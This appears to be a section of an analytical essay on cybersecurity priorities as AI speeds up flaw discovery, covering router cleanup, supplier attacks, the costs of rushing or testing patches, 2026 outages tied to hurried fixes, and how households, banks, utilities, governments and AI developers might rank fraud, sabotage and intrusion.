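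Governments can clean up equipment whose owners won't. In December 2023, the FBI obtained court permission to delete Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. It also blocked the malware from returning, but only until the owner restarted the router. Many of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued updates. Researchers later reported that the group was rebuilding its network. Replacing the routers would have been a more lasting fix, but their owners had little reason to pay for it because most of the danger was to other people.

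Attackers also reach their targets through partners and suppliers. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* counted 178 cases of malicious activity against 90 of the EU institutions' partner organisations. Attackers often used a partner's hijacked email account to send phishing messages that appeared to come from a trusted colleague. CERT-EU also tracked attacks on 32 companies that provide services to the institutions. One of those companies had access to an institution's internal systems, and the attack on it led to a significant incident at that institution.

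A large buyer can refuse to buy from careless suppliers. In the World Economic Forum survey, 70% of chief executives at well-prepared companies said they built security into purchasing. A small firm can't inspect its software supplier, but it can limit what the supplier's account can reach and close the account when the contract ends. Those steps also help against fraudsters and saboteurs who get in through a supplier's account.

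### Finding flaws with AI and the race to patch

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, with the aim of helping everyone. If a software company finds a flaw before attackers do and repairs it, every customer can become safer without buying anything.

Each customer still has to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw. The NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large proportion that do not. It also saw only a "remote chance" (5% or less on the British government's scale) that everybody would have AI tools for defence by 2027. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) that AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

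Installing updates immediately is risky because some of them break things. Suppose a breach of an office system would cost a company $1 million, and the chance of one is 0.02% each day until the company installs an update. Each day of waiting then costs $200 on average. If five days of testing cut the chance of a faulty update from 5% to 1%, and a faulty update causes $50,000 of disruption, testing saves an average of $2,000 and adds $1,000 in expected breach losses, so the company should test first.

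If AI makes attackers five times as likely to strike on any given day, five days of testing adds $5,000 in expected losses from attacks and still saves only $2,000, so the company should install the update immediately. It will then suffer five times as many faulty updates as before, even if nobody attacks it. In a plant where a faulty update costs $500,000, testing saves $20,000 and remains worthwhile. The plant would do better to isolate the equipment while it tests.

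Something like this may have happened at the NSA. In October 2026, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install fixes. On 17 November, an internal NSA network for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that fixes made after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the outage occurred during "scheduled routine maintenance", as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. Installing updates is routine maintenance, so both statements can be true.

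Not every outage that month should be blamed on AI. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, before the PHP alert, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. However, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a news report, based on anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to repair weaknesses AI had found.

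McAfee also quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who said that AI had tripled the rate at which people discover flaws and that the average time before attackers exploit one had fallen to minus seven days. This means that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, a week before a fix exists. Faster updating can't prevent those attacks. Separating networks and limiting what each account can do still help, because they reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw that has no fix yet.

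More outages seem likely. "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service," Clayton said, as quoted in *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026). In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. The repairs may still have been worthwhile, because a few hours without a network usually does much less harm than a successful intrusion. But estimates of the harm from AI-enabled attacks should include the harm caused by hurrying to prevent them.

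### What each defender would put first

A household should put fraud first, because it can lose its savings in an afternoon and can't protect the controllers at the waterworks. Passkeys on email and bank accounts are free, and never making a large payment on the day someone asks for it would stop many scams. Storing a few days' supply of bottled water is most of what a household can do about sabotage, and the water is just as useful if a main bursts.

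A British bank would probably also rank fraud first, because it has to repay many of the victims. An American bank generally has to refund payments that a criminal made without the customer's permission, but not payments that the customer was tricked into making. Under these rules, it has more reason than a British bank to rank intrusion or a long outage first, even if its customers lose just as much to fraud.

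The small water utility would misjudge which threat matters more if it counted only its own losses. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of losing $120,000 to a false invoice, or $2,400 a year on average. It also has a 1% chance each year of an attack on its controllers that would cost the town $3 million, including $100,000 in repairs paid by the utility. The utility's average loss from such an attack is $1,000 a year, less than half its loss from fraud, but the average cost to the town is $30,000 a year, over twelve times the loss from fraud.

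Disconnecting the controllers might cost $5,000 a year in extra driving and prevent four-fifths of that harm. This would save the town $24,000 but the utility only $800, so a manager who looked only at the utility's accounts would leave the controllers online. The call-back check might cost $50 a year and prevent $2,000 of fraud, which is a much better return per dollar. The utility should start the calls right away and spend nearly all of its security budget on the controllers.

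A national government should focus most on harm that nobody else has enough reason to prevent. Industrial controllers and hidden access to essential services therefore rank near the top, since utilities and router owners suffer only part of the harm when they neglect these threats. Fewer than 45% of private-sector chief executives in the World Economic Forum survey were confident in their country's ability to respond to a major attack on critical infrastructure. Fraud still needs government action, but much of that action consists of rules for banks and online platforms, which cost the treasury little. A government can therefore make fraud its first priority in legislation while giving controllers the first claim on its budget.

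An AI developer has the best reason to put automated intrusion first. It can test whether a model can take over a network, restrict who uses that ability and close the accounts of people who abuse it, but it can't call a supplier or disconnect a pump. Fraud is harder for the developer to recognise than a long intrusion, though the developer could still watch for accounts that hold hundreds of affectionate conversations at once. It has much less control once somebody can download an equally capable model, and most of the work then falls to the other four.
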